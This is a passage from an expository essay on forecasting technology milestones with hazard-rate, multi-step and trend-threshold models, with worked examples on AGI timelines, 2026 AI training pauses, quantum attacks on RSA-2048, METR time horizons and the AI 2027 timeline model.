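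Electricity is another bottleneck, but its size is harder to judge. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* notes that applications for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly because of data centres. Developers apply early and ask for more than they need because they could lose their place by waiting, so the queue is a poor measure of how much power AI companies will lack.

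Demand for AI is causing both shortages, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent. Suppose each has a 30% chance of halving the hazard for the whole window. If the shortages are independent and their effects multiply, the probability of the milestone is 28.7%. If they always occur together and only the tighter one reduces the hazard, because a company without chips can't use extra power, the probability is 33.1%.

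The spending that makes memory scarce also pays for research and new factories. A collapse in demand would end the shortage, but it would probably slow the research too. A forecaster who enters "the shortage ends early" as an inciting consideration should therefore check why it ended.

The contest entry has a similar overlap. The entrant listed unemployment caused by AI as a tailwind, because it would free money for investment, and listed government spending in response to that unemployment as a headwind. The 18% chance of the headwind assumes that unemployment, or the threat of it, has already become serious. But the entrant drew random values for each scenario as if the scenarios were unrelated.

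### Pauses in training

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. The company paused training again after an incident in September and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

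Anthropic followed with a longer delay. Ortutay (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that the company was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks.

Even if an entire field stopped for two weeks, the effect would be small. At a hazard of 5% a year, the halt removes 0.05 × 2/52, or 0.0019, from the cumulative hazard. The probability of arrival within one year falls by about 0.2 points, from 4.9% to 4.7%. With a deadline 16 years away, the probability falls by less than 0.1 points, because the milestone will often arrive later in the window anyway. A six-week halt lowers the one-year probability by about 0.55 points.

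These figures overstate the effect of the actual pauses because each involved only one company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic accounted for a third of the field's hazard, its six-week delay would lower the one-year probability by less than 0.2 points.

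Smaller research projects continued during the delay and made up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. A release pause halts progress to a milestone that requires public release, but if the milestone only requires the system to exist, the pause changes the hazard only if it also slows research.

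### When the trials are units of effort

In the model so far, each year of halt permanently removes a year of hazard. This is right if a trial is a calendar year in which people work on the problem. If a trial is a unit of effort, the effect of a halt depends on what happens to the resources while work is stopped.

Suppose a field's total research grows 11% a year, its hazard is 3%, and a five-year halt starting in 2032 is certain. If the workforce stops growing during the halt and then resumes from where it was, the field runs five years late and the 16-year probability falls from 38.1% to 28.1%, as in the calendar-year model.

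But students might keep training for the field during the halt, and companies might keep buying computers. Suppose the workforce returns in 2037 at the size it would have reached without the halt. Total research by the start of 2043 is then 4.16 times what it was at the start of 2027, compared with 5.31 times without the halt. The cumulative hazard is 0.41, and the probability is 33.6%. The halt lowers the probability by 4.5 percentage points instead of 10, because the field has done less work by 2037 and each new year of research adds a larger percentage to the total.

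When a trial is a new record for the largest training run, a halt may have no lasting effect. If companies keep buying chips during the halt, the first run afterward can be as large as it would have been without the halt. The halt then lowers the probability of reaching the milestone only for deadlines before that run.

Assuming a full catch-up is probably too optimistic, because researchers learn from each run before designing the next. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a more gradual catch-up. In his scenario, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and half of it normally goes to research on stronger models. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power. If it used the usual half, it would have four times as much computing power for research at each stage as on the original path.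 Because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the laboratory would work twice as fast and gradually make up the lost year.

A forecaster should therefore consider what a halt stops, because a ban on training runs that still allows chip purchases reduces the hazard much less than one that also closes the chip factories.

### Blocks that respond to progress

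In the worked example, the 2032 halt had a 20% chance however close the technology was, but real halts often depend on progress. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In September OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough. Ortutay reports that Amodei has called for a law under which regulators could block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

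A block of this kind is most likely when the milestone is closest. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast world, with a hazard of 5% a year, and a slow world, with a hazard of 1%. The average probability of reaching the milestone within 16 years is 34.9%. A halt would remove five years of hazard.

| Chance of a halt in the fast world | Chance of a halt in the slow world | Probability of the milestone |
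|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 33.2% |
| 40% | 0% | 32.4% |

The last two rows have the same average chance of a halt, 20%. The halt lowers the forecast by 2.6 points when progress makes it more likely, but by only 1.7 points when its chance doesn't depend on progress, because in the first case it tends to occur where there is more hazard to remove.

A responsive halt is also evidence about the hazard. In the last row, a forecaster who learns that the halt will happen knows they are in the fast world. Their probability should rise from 32.4% to 42.3%, even though the halt delays the milestone. News of a pause can therefore justify a higher forecast if developers or governments paused because progress was faster than they expected.

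Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence of this kind. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. A company might do that because it expects powerful models soon or because of public pressure.

### Political events that nobody has listed

One academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected that political events change the chance of success and that nobody can list them all. For example, a government hostile to AI research might come to power, or one country might make a breakthrough and another might attack it to avoid coming second.

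The best reply is that the base rate already includes the average effect of events like these. Researchers in several fields on Davidson's list of ambitious technologies worked through two world wars, a depression and several hostile governments. Some of these events slowed research, while others, especially the wars, increased its funding. A forecaster using that record needs to adjust only for political events that are more likely now, or would have a larger effect, than in the past.

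This reply is weaker for events without a precedent. No field on Davidson's list faced a law that would stop its work if it succeeded too quickly, so the forecaster can't estimate the average effect of such a law from the record. The forecaster has to add the law to the model separately and choose its probability mostly by judgement.

It can be unclear even whether a political event would hasten or delay a milestone. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forecast that multiplies the probabilities of several required steps, suggested that a great-power war over Taiwan might raise the chance of AGI. War could cut off the supply of advanced chips, but it could also prompt a crash programme.

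If a forecaster is certain that a war will happen and thinks it equally likely to double or halve the 3% hazard, the 16-year probability is 62% with the doubled hazard and 21% with the halved one. The average is 41.5%, close to the original 38.1%. Reporting only the average hides how much depends on the war, so the two separate figures are more useful for planning.

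## Milestones that need several steps

Many milestones need several achievements. To break RSA-2048, for example, engineers need quantum bits with low error rates, a way to correct the remaining errors, and a machine large enough to run the calculation. A forecaster can give each achievement its own hazard rate, but then has to decide whether people can work on all of them at once or must finish one before starting the next.

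### Three steps in parallel or in sequence

Suppose a milestone needs three steps, each with a constant hazard of 10% a year and therefore a mean wait of 10 years. If work on all three starts now, each has a probability of 1 − exp(−2), or 86.5%, of finishing by a deadline 20 years away. If they succeed independently, the probability that all three finish by then is 0.865³, or 65%.

If each step can start only after the previous one has finished, the probability falls to 32%. Write r for the hazard rate of a single step. The probability that fewer than three steps have finished after t years is

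exp(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2)

The terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one or two finished steps. With rt = 2 the bracket equals 5, so the probability of missing the deadline is 0.135 × 5, or 68%.

| Years elapsed | Parallel: probability so far | Parallel: hazard per year | Sequence: probability so far | Sequence: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
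| 10 | 25% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 65% | 8.6% | 32% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 95% | 9.8% | 76% | 6.2% |

The hazard of the milestone starts near zero and rises, even though each step has a constant hazard. A sequence can reach the milestone in the next moment only if exactly two steps have already finished. Its hazard is therefore r times the probability of that, given that the milestone hasn't arrived:

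h(t) = r × ((rt)²/2) / (1 + rt + (rt)²/2)

If the milestone has not yet happened, the probability that only the last step remains is zero at the start, 20% after 10 years and 40% after 20. After a very long wait, this probability approaches 100% and the hazard approaches 10% a year. A forecaster who ignored the steps and chose a constant hazard to match the 32% probability over 20 years would give 18% for the first ten years instead of 8%.

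Knowing how many steps have finished changes the forecast even more. If ten years pass without the milestone, its chance of arriving in the next ten is 26%, averaged over the number of steps that may have finished. The chance is 8% if none has finished and 63% if two have.

A forecaster can also reach the 32% by multiplying conditional probabilities. The first step has an 86% chance of meeting the deadline. If it does, the second has a 69% chance, and if both do, the third has a 54% chance. All three steps are equally hard, but the later ones get lower probabilities because they have less time left.

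### Ten conditional probabilities

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Their definition includes physical work, so the milestone is harder to reach than AGI as Davidson defines it.

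| Step | Probability by 2043, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
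| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

A derailment is a disruption that pushes the milestone past 2043. The first five factors multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so the forecast is 0.4%.

Ten equal factors of 0.58 would give the same result, about 0.4%, while ten factors of 0.68 would give about 2%. Raising every factor by ten percentage points therefore multiplies the answer by about five, and hardly anyone can estimate a factor such as the supply of robots in 2043 that precisely. Random errors would partly cancel across the ten factors, but consistent pessimism would not. A forecast of 10% would need an average factor of 0.79, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered unreasonably high.

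Their method doesn't use hazard rates, so the 0.4% estimate applies only to 2043. To forecast for another year, they have to estimate every factor again. Their figure for 2100 is about 41%, the same as multiplying ten factors of about 0.91. When someone asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought".

Converting these figures gives a hazard of about 0.02% a year until 2043, 0.3% from 2043 to 2053, and 1.1% for the rest of the century. A sequence of steps produces this kind of rise. Sanders expects the hazard to fall again eventually, because a very long wait would suggest that some ingredient is still missing and hard to get.

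### Steps that succeed together

Critics objected that the steps are closely correlated. Better algorithms reduce the cost of running AI, and cheap AI would attract money for robots, chips and power stations. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can therefore make the result far too low.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to an easy world, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and a hard world, where each has a 26% chance. Any one step then has a 58% chance, and multiplying ten of these chances together gives 0.4%. But the probability that all ten steps succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy world. The chance of each step, given that all earlier steps succeeded, starts at 58%, rises to 76% and then 85%, and approaches 90%, because each success makes the easy world more likely.

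Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each of their factors is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Without that condition, they would have put the chip and power factor far below 46%. Sanders added that their forecasts assume that early AGI, or something close to it, would rapidly speed up progress and investment. If their conditional probabilities are right, multiplying them gives the correct answer even if the steps are correlated.

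Conditional probabilities are hard to judge, though, because the forecaster must imagine a world very different from today's. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their war factor largely on the risk to Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is concentrated. But the factor is conditional on chip production having already grown massively, in which case Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer may have anchored too much on today's production.

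Correcting the war factor barely changes the result. Lowering the risk of derailment by war from 30% to 10% raises the forecast from 0.4% to 0.5%. Removing all derailment risks would raise it only to 1.1%, so the disagreement is mainly about the first five steps.

The 16% for running costs has the largest effect. It depends on an estimate of how much computation an AGI needs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based partly on the human brain. They were open to a somewhat lower estimate, and said that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final forecast would then be 0.6% to 0.9%.

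### Other routes to the milestone

A product of ten factors also leaves out any future in which one step fails but the milestone arrives anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls a version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and forgetting the alternatives to them.

Splitting a forecast into stages can work well. Businesses do it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers. But they can measure the rate at each stage, and most customers have to pass through all of them.

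Critics doubted that every step was necessary for transformative AGI. For example, very efficient algorithms might make a massive increase in chip production unnecessary. AI that learned no faster than a person might still be enough, because developers could run many copies at once. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that each number is above its own average. If the numbers are independent and have symmetric distributions, that gives 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 2.

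Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had considered a wide range of computing needs when judging chip production, so the factor does allow for efficient algorithms. They also defended the learning step. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars are taking longer than teenagers to learn to drive, and argued that learning is slow when developers must repeatedly deploy a system, gather data and retrain it.

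These replies support particular factors, but they don't fully answer the objection. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the chance that all ten steps happen. This equals the chance of the milestone only if every step is necessary, and is otherwise a lower limit on it.

The list of derailments has a similar gap, because it includes disruptions that delay the milestone but none that bring it forward. One critic suggested three that could bring it forward: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent system that makes key breakthroughs, and rapid economic growth that brings in investment. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing a project that would otherwise miss 2043, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, the forecast is still 3.3%.

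The 5% figures are probably too high. If transformative AGI is as unlikely by 2043 as the first five factors imply, most projects that miss the deadline will miss it by decades, and few events could speed them up by that much. But even the 1% figures raise the forecast about eightfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hadn't assigned any probability to these events, and Sanders agreed that doing so gives much higher numbers.

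### Success just before the deadline

Another objection is that a 62% chance of derailment looks too high. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of finishing by 2043, then if they do finish in time, it will probably be just before the deadline, with little time left for a war or a depression to cause trouble.

Sanders replied that the first five factors give the probability of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the probability that nothing does. The derailments therefore don't come after the first five steps, and a war in 2030 can count as a derailment even if the algorithms would have arrived in 2040.

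On that reading, a late finish makes derailment more likely, because a short delay is enough to miss the deadline. In the three-step example, a three-year halt at any point within the 20 years lowers the chance of completing a single step from 86% to 82%, a loss of about one success in twenty. The chance of completing all three steps falls from 32% to 24%, a loss of one in four.

The reply is sound, but the critic also noticed that some of the paper's arguments about derailment assume that AGI already exists. One such argument is that someone could use AGI to create a pandemic. Sanders expects AGI to arrive well before transformative AGI, which leaves time for such a pandemic. The forecaster still has to estimate how much time, but the ten factors don't include that estimate.

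### What explicit times would settle

A model that gave every step a hazard rate would remove the timing problem. It would calculate how much time remains after each step and how often a disruption comes early enough to matter. It would also give a probability for 2053 or 2100 without ten new judgements, as long as the hazard rates stayed valid.

The other two objections would remain. To represent correlation, the forecaster would have to add something the steps share, such as an uncertain overall speed of AI progress. The forecaster would also have to identify any alternative routes and model their steps, because using explicit times doesn't reveal which routes exist. If a milestone had two independent routes, each a sequence like the one above, the chance of reaching it within 20 years would be 54% instead of 32%.

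Explicit times also make it easier to update the forecast when a step finishes. In the three-step sequence, replacing the first factor with 100% raises the probability from 32% to 37%. But if the first step finished in year 5, the other two have 15 years left and the probability is 44%. If it finished in year 15, the probability is 9%.

Events since 2023 are relevant to several of the ten factors. AI systems help AI researchers, which affects the chance of finding the algorithms, and the memory shortage affects chip production. The training pauses of 2026 are a form of delay caused by AI, and Amodei's call for a law to block some models concerns regulation.

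*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all shifted towards earlier dates. The shift includes forecasts of the full automation of labour, which is close to the milestone Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose. This is a reason to think their estimate of 0.4% was too low, but it doesn't show which factors were wrong.

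A forecaster who now treated the algorithms and fast learning as certain, and changed nothing else, would get 1.7%. Treating low running costs as certain too would raise that to 10%. If those steps finished early, the remaining factors should probably rise as well, but the 2023 figures don't include the dates needed to calculate by how much.

### Davidson's several goals

Davidson also tried a model in which AGI requires several independent goals, such as human-level vision, language and planning. He gave each goal its own prior, of the kind he used for AGI as a whole, and multiplied the probabilities of achieving them. He chose the first-trial probability for each goal so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years matched the one-goal model. The table gives the resulting probability of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

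| First-trial probability with one goal | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |

Adding goals makes early success much less likely but slightly raises the result for 2036. In the 1/300 case, AGI has a 25% chance in the first 100 years, so each of two goals needs a 50% chance over the same period. The probability of AGI in the first year then falls from 1/300 to about 1/10,000, because both goals would have to be met in that year.

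Because the 100-year total is fixed, the probability removed from the early years is added to later ones. The probability that AGI arrives in 2021–2036 is 3.5% with one goal and 4.5% with two. Dividing the 4.5% by the 84.7% chance that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2020 gives 5.3%, which matches Davidson's 5.4% apart from rounding.

Requiring goals to be met in sequence has a stronger effect of the same kind. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI is lower than in the one-goal model for about 50 years, then rises above it. After that, the two chances differ by at most a factor of about two in Davidson's simulations.

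The forecast depends heavily on the fixed total. Someone who instead fixed a low probability for the first 500 years and assumed 100 goals could get a very low probability for 2036. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in that view, but reasonable to give it some weight.

His results also stay similar because he assumes only that at least one goal was unfinished in 2020, without specifying how many. In the two-goal case, there is a 56% chance that one goal remains, which gives an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036, and a 44% chance that both remain, which gives 0.8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, treated all their steps as unfinished in 2023, which is one reason their forecast is much lower than his.

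## Models in which a measured trend crosses a threshold

In a *threshold model*, a milestone arrives when some growing quantity, such as the number of quantum bits in the largest machine, reaches a required level. The forecaster picks the quantity, fits a trend to its past growth and sets the level, which together give a date without a hazard rate or a list of steps to judge. Davidson's compute-based trials also follow a growing quantity, but each increase only brings a chance of success. In a threshold model, the probability of the milestone goes from zero to one when the quantity reaches the required level.

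### From a trend to a hazard rate

If a quantity doubles every d years and has to grow from its present level M to a level L, the wait is

T = d × log₂(L/M)

The logarithm counts the doublings. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 20 years at two years each.

With fixed inputs, the formula gives a single date, and the hazard rate is zero until then. A forecaster who is uncertain about the inputs can assign them probabilities and get a distribution of dates. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 3 years, and the milestone is equally likely to need 8, 10 or 12 doublings. The table gives the wait in years for each combination.

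| Doubling time | 8 doublings | 10 doublings | 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 2 years | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 years | 24 | 30 | 36 |

None of the nine waits ends in the first ten years, so the hazard rate in that decade is zero. Two end in years 11 to 15, which is a 22% chance, or about 5% a year. Three of the remaining seven end in years 16 to 20, or about 11% a year, and two of the last four in years 21 to 25, or 14% a year. For a smooth distribution with density f(t) and cumulative probability F(t), the same division gives

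h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

An error in the present level has the same effect as an error in the required level, because only their ratio matters. If the true present level is half the measured one, the wait is one doubling time longer.

These hazard rates suit a forecaster who learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived. A forecaster who also measures the quantity can do better, because ten years of measurements should show which doubling time was right. If it was two years, the milestone is then 6, 10 or 14 years away, depending on the required level, which is still uncertain. A forecaster who only counts failures has no comparable way to learn before the milestone arrives. But measuring the quantity helps only if that quantity determines when the milestone happens.

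### A trend for breaking RSA-2048

Quantum computers store information in quantum bits, or qubits. Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number required depends on the error rate, so the number of physical qubits alone is a poor measure of progress.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the two into a measure they call generalized logical qubits. For a machine with N physical qubits and an error rate of p in operations on two qubits, the measure is

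N / [4 × log(√10 × p/10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01/p) + 1]²

The error rate allowed for a logical qubit is 10⁻¹⁸, and 0.01 is roughly the error rate above which the chosen method of error correction stops working. If one operation in a thousand fails, the bracket equals 63, so a logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. If one in ten thousand fails, it takes 900. The measure can be less than one, so it also covers machines too small to hold a single logical qubit.

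The model's threshold is 4,100 logical qubits, about the number that Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, needs to break RSA-2048. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that requires 16 million physical qubits.

Only 12 of the 40 machines with known error rates were accurate enough for the measure to be defined. Sevilla and Riedel therefore fitted qubit counts and error rates separately, using 39 papers on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020. They kept only record-setting results, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity, and combined the two lines. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 datasets at random from the 39 papers, allowing repeats, and refitted the lines to each one.

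They put the chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 at under 5%. Their median date was early 2050, and 95% of the crossings came before mid-2058. The last column of the table converts these dates into hazard rates.

| Period | Probability by the end of the period | Implied hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 to mid-2039 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Mid-2039 to early 2050 | 50% | 6% |
| Early 2050 to mid-2058 | 95% | 27% |

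The 27% rate is hard to defend because it means that after 30 years of failure, a forecaster should expect success within about two and a half years. The rate climbs so high because the resampling covers only errors in fitting the lines, not the chance that a trend bends or that the required level is wrong. Sevilla and Riedel said their own probabilities did not exactly match the model's.

They also considered the model optimistic. It combines the best qubit count with the best error rate, even if they come from different machines and designers have to trade one against the other. It also assumes that error rates will keep falling exponentially, which some experts doubted. But fitting only results from 2014 onwards, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, made the predicted crossing substantially earlier. Fitting every paper instead of only the records made it later.

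The same model predicted the first generalized logical qubit between early 2026 and early 2033. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, report that one experimental system has already held up to 96 logical qubits, but those qubits make far more errors than Sevilla and Riedel's measure allows, so they don't settle whether the forecast was right. IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor would count as only 0.28 of a generalized logical qubit even if one operation in a thousand failed.

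### When the required level falls

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen since 2020 from about 20 million to under one million. Researchers achieved this reduction by improving the arithmetic and error correction, not the hardware, and the new estimate still assumes an error rate of one in a thousand.

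Gershteyn and Alber list machines with up to about 1,200 physical qubits and assume that this maximum doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. A twentyfold cut in the number of qubits required removes 4.3 doublings. The table applies their range of doubling times from mid-2026.

| Physical qubits required | Doublings left | Crossing at one year each | Crossing at 2.5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14.0 | 2040 | 2061 |
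| 1 million | 9.7 | 2036 | 2050 |

The cut brings the crossing forward by 4 to 11 years. These dates show when a machine might have enough qubits, not when it could run the attack.

The present level is also debatable. Mothukuri and Parizi mention an array of 6,100 atomic qubits, which Gershteyn and Alber leave out of their comparison. Starting from that array would reduce the number of doublings needed by another 2.4, but trapping thousands of atoms falls far short of computing with them.

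If the requirement keeps falling, the forecaster has to model two trends. When the number of qubits doubles every d years and the requirement halves every r years, the gap closes by 1/d + 1/r doublings a year. With d = 2 and r = 10, that is 0.6 a year, compared with 0.5 if the requirement were fixed, so closing a gap of 9.7 doublings takes 16 years instead of 19.

The halving time is hard to choose. Gershteyn and Alber use a range of 4 to 20 years. The estimated number of logical qubits needed to break elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and Ethereum, roughly halved between 2017 and 2026, a rate within their range. But estimates of the physical qubits needed fell from 317 million in 2022 to under 500,000 in 2026. Part of that drop reflects different assumptions, since the 2022 figure was for an attack that finishes within an hour.

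### Two humps in one forecast

*Quantum Horizon* forecasts when a quantum computer will be able to break elliptic-curve encryption. On the latest estimates this takes about half as many physical qubits as RSA-2048, so a machine for RSA-2048 would come about one doubling later. The forecast combines four signals:

- The largest machine's qubit count doubles every 1 to 2.5 years.
- The requirement halves every 4 to 20 years.
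- Once a machine has enough qubits, engineers need another 2 to 12 years to make it work reliably at that scale.
- Surveys of quantum computing experts give separate estimates of the date.

Gershteyn and Alber built a threshold model from the first three signals and ran it thousands of times with random values from these ranges. They then combined the results with the surveys, giving each equal weight. The threshold model centres on about 2052 and the surveys on 2038 to 2040, so the combined distribution has two peaks. Its median, about 2046, falls in the dip between them, and they recommend using the probabilities by given dates instead.

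The forecast probabilities are about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These imply a hazard rate of about 2% a year until 2035, 3.5% from 2035 to 2040, and 5.6% in the 2040s.

The 2035 figure is 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and 24% if they get three-quarters. A weighted average can give both results only if the surveys alone imply about 32% and the threshold model alone implies almost 0%. The one-in-six chance is therefore half the experts' estimate, and the hardware trends affect it only by reducing the weight on that estimate.

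The accuracy of the surveys therefore matters. Mothukuri and Parizi cite a 2024 survey of 47 experts in which the estimated chance of such a machine by 2034 was 34%, twice the figure in the 2022 survey. The experts may have been responding to real advances, such as Google's demonstration in 2024 that adding qubits can reduce errors. But unless the advances between the surveys were large enough to justify doubling the estimate, at least one of the two estimates was wrong.

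The threshold model's estimate of zero is probably also too low. Davidson's method gave 2.9% for RSA-2048 by the end of 2036 without using any qubit data. A threshold model can justify a lower probability only if its ranges include every plausible surprise. The number of physical qubits needed has recently fallen much faster than by half every four years.

### AI and the length of tasks

The best-known trend in AI is the rise in METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

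In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). If the milestone is a model that can complete a task that takes a person a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Wait | Crossing, counted from April 2026 |
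|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit to models since 2024 | 20 months | December 2027 |
| 4 months | A forecaster's estimate from April 2026 | 28 months | August 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original fit to 2019–2025 | 49 months | May 2030 |

The rate matters more than the exact requirement. Tripling the requirement to three work-years adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the middle rate.

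The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, at the limit of what METR's test can measure. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and the strongest models now complete some of the hardest ones. Lee notes that the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at the middle rate. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 64 hours, the work-year crossing would come eight months sooner. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that results for new models may come late or not at all, so the present level could also be out of date.

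The measured growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its test with a larger one, and the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. This shortens the forecast wait for a milestone seven doublings away from 38 months to 30.

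The required success rate also changes the forecast. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% instead of 50% adds 3.4 doublings, or more than a year at the middle rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the fast growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Until then, developers can increase the computing used for reinforcement learning faster than the budget as a whole. If the first three doublings take four months each and the last four take seven months each, the time horizon will reach one work-year in 40 months.

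### The AI 2027 curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. A timelines model accompanied it. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a computational physicist, explains how the model works and criticizes it.

The milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Of the two forecasters who judged what horizon such a coder would need, Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years.

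They gave roughly 40% of the weight to a steady doubling time and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months from below, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. The table compares the two curves, using work-years of 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as the extra months until the coder becomes cheap.

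| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Wait with steady doubling | Wait with shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80. That difference adds 28 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months if doubling times shrink. With shrinking doubling times, raising the required horizon to a trillion years would add only another 8 months. On this faster curve, the 10% rate of shrinkage matters far more than the required horizon or the starting level, yet the forecasters treated it as exactly known.

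titotal found little support for the 10%. One of the forecasters' arguments was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, partly because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks. METR's data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the same 11 points, and both matched them closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date.

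Another objection concerned the speed-up from AI helping with research. The model applied it to every curve, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI assistance was 3% to 30%.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had promoted did not represent the model's typical output. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. They argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, so doublings should get faster at long horizons. They added that forecasters have to estimate important factors even when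 data are missing, and that nobody had published a better model.

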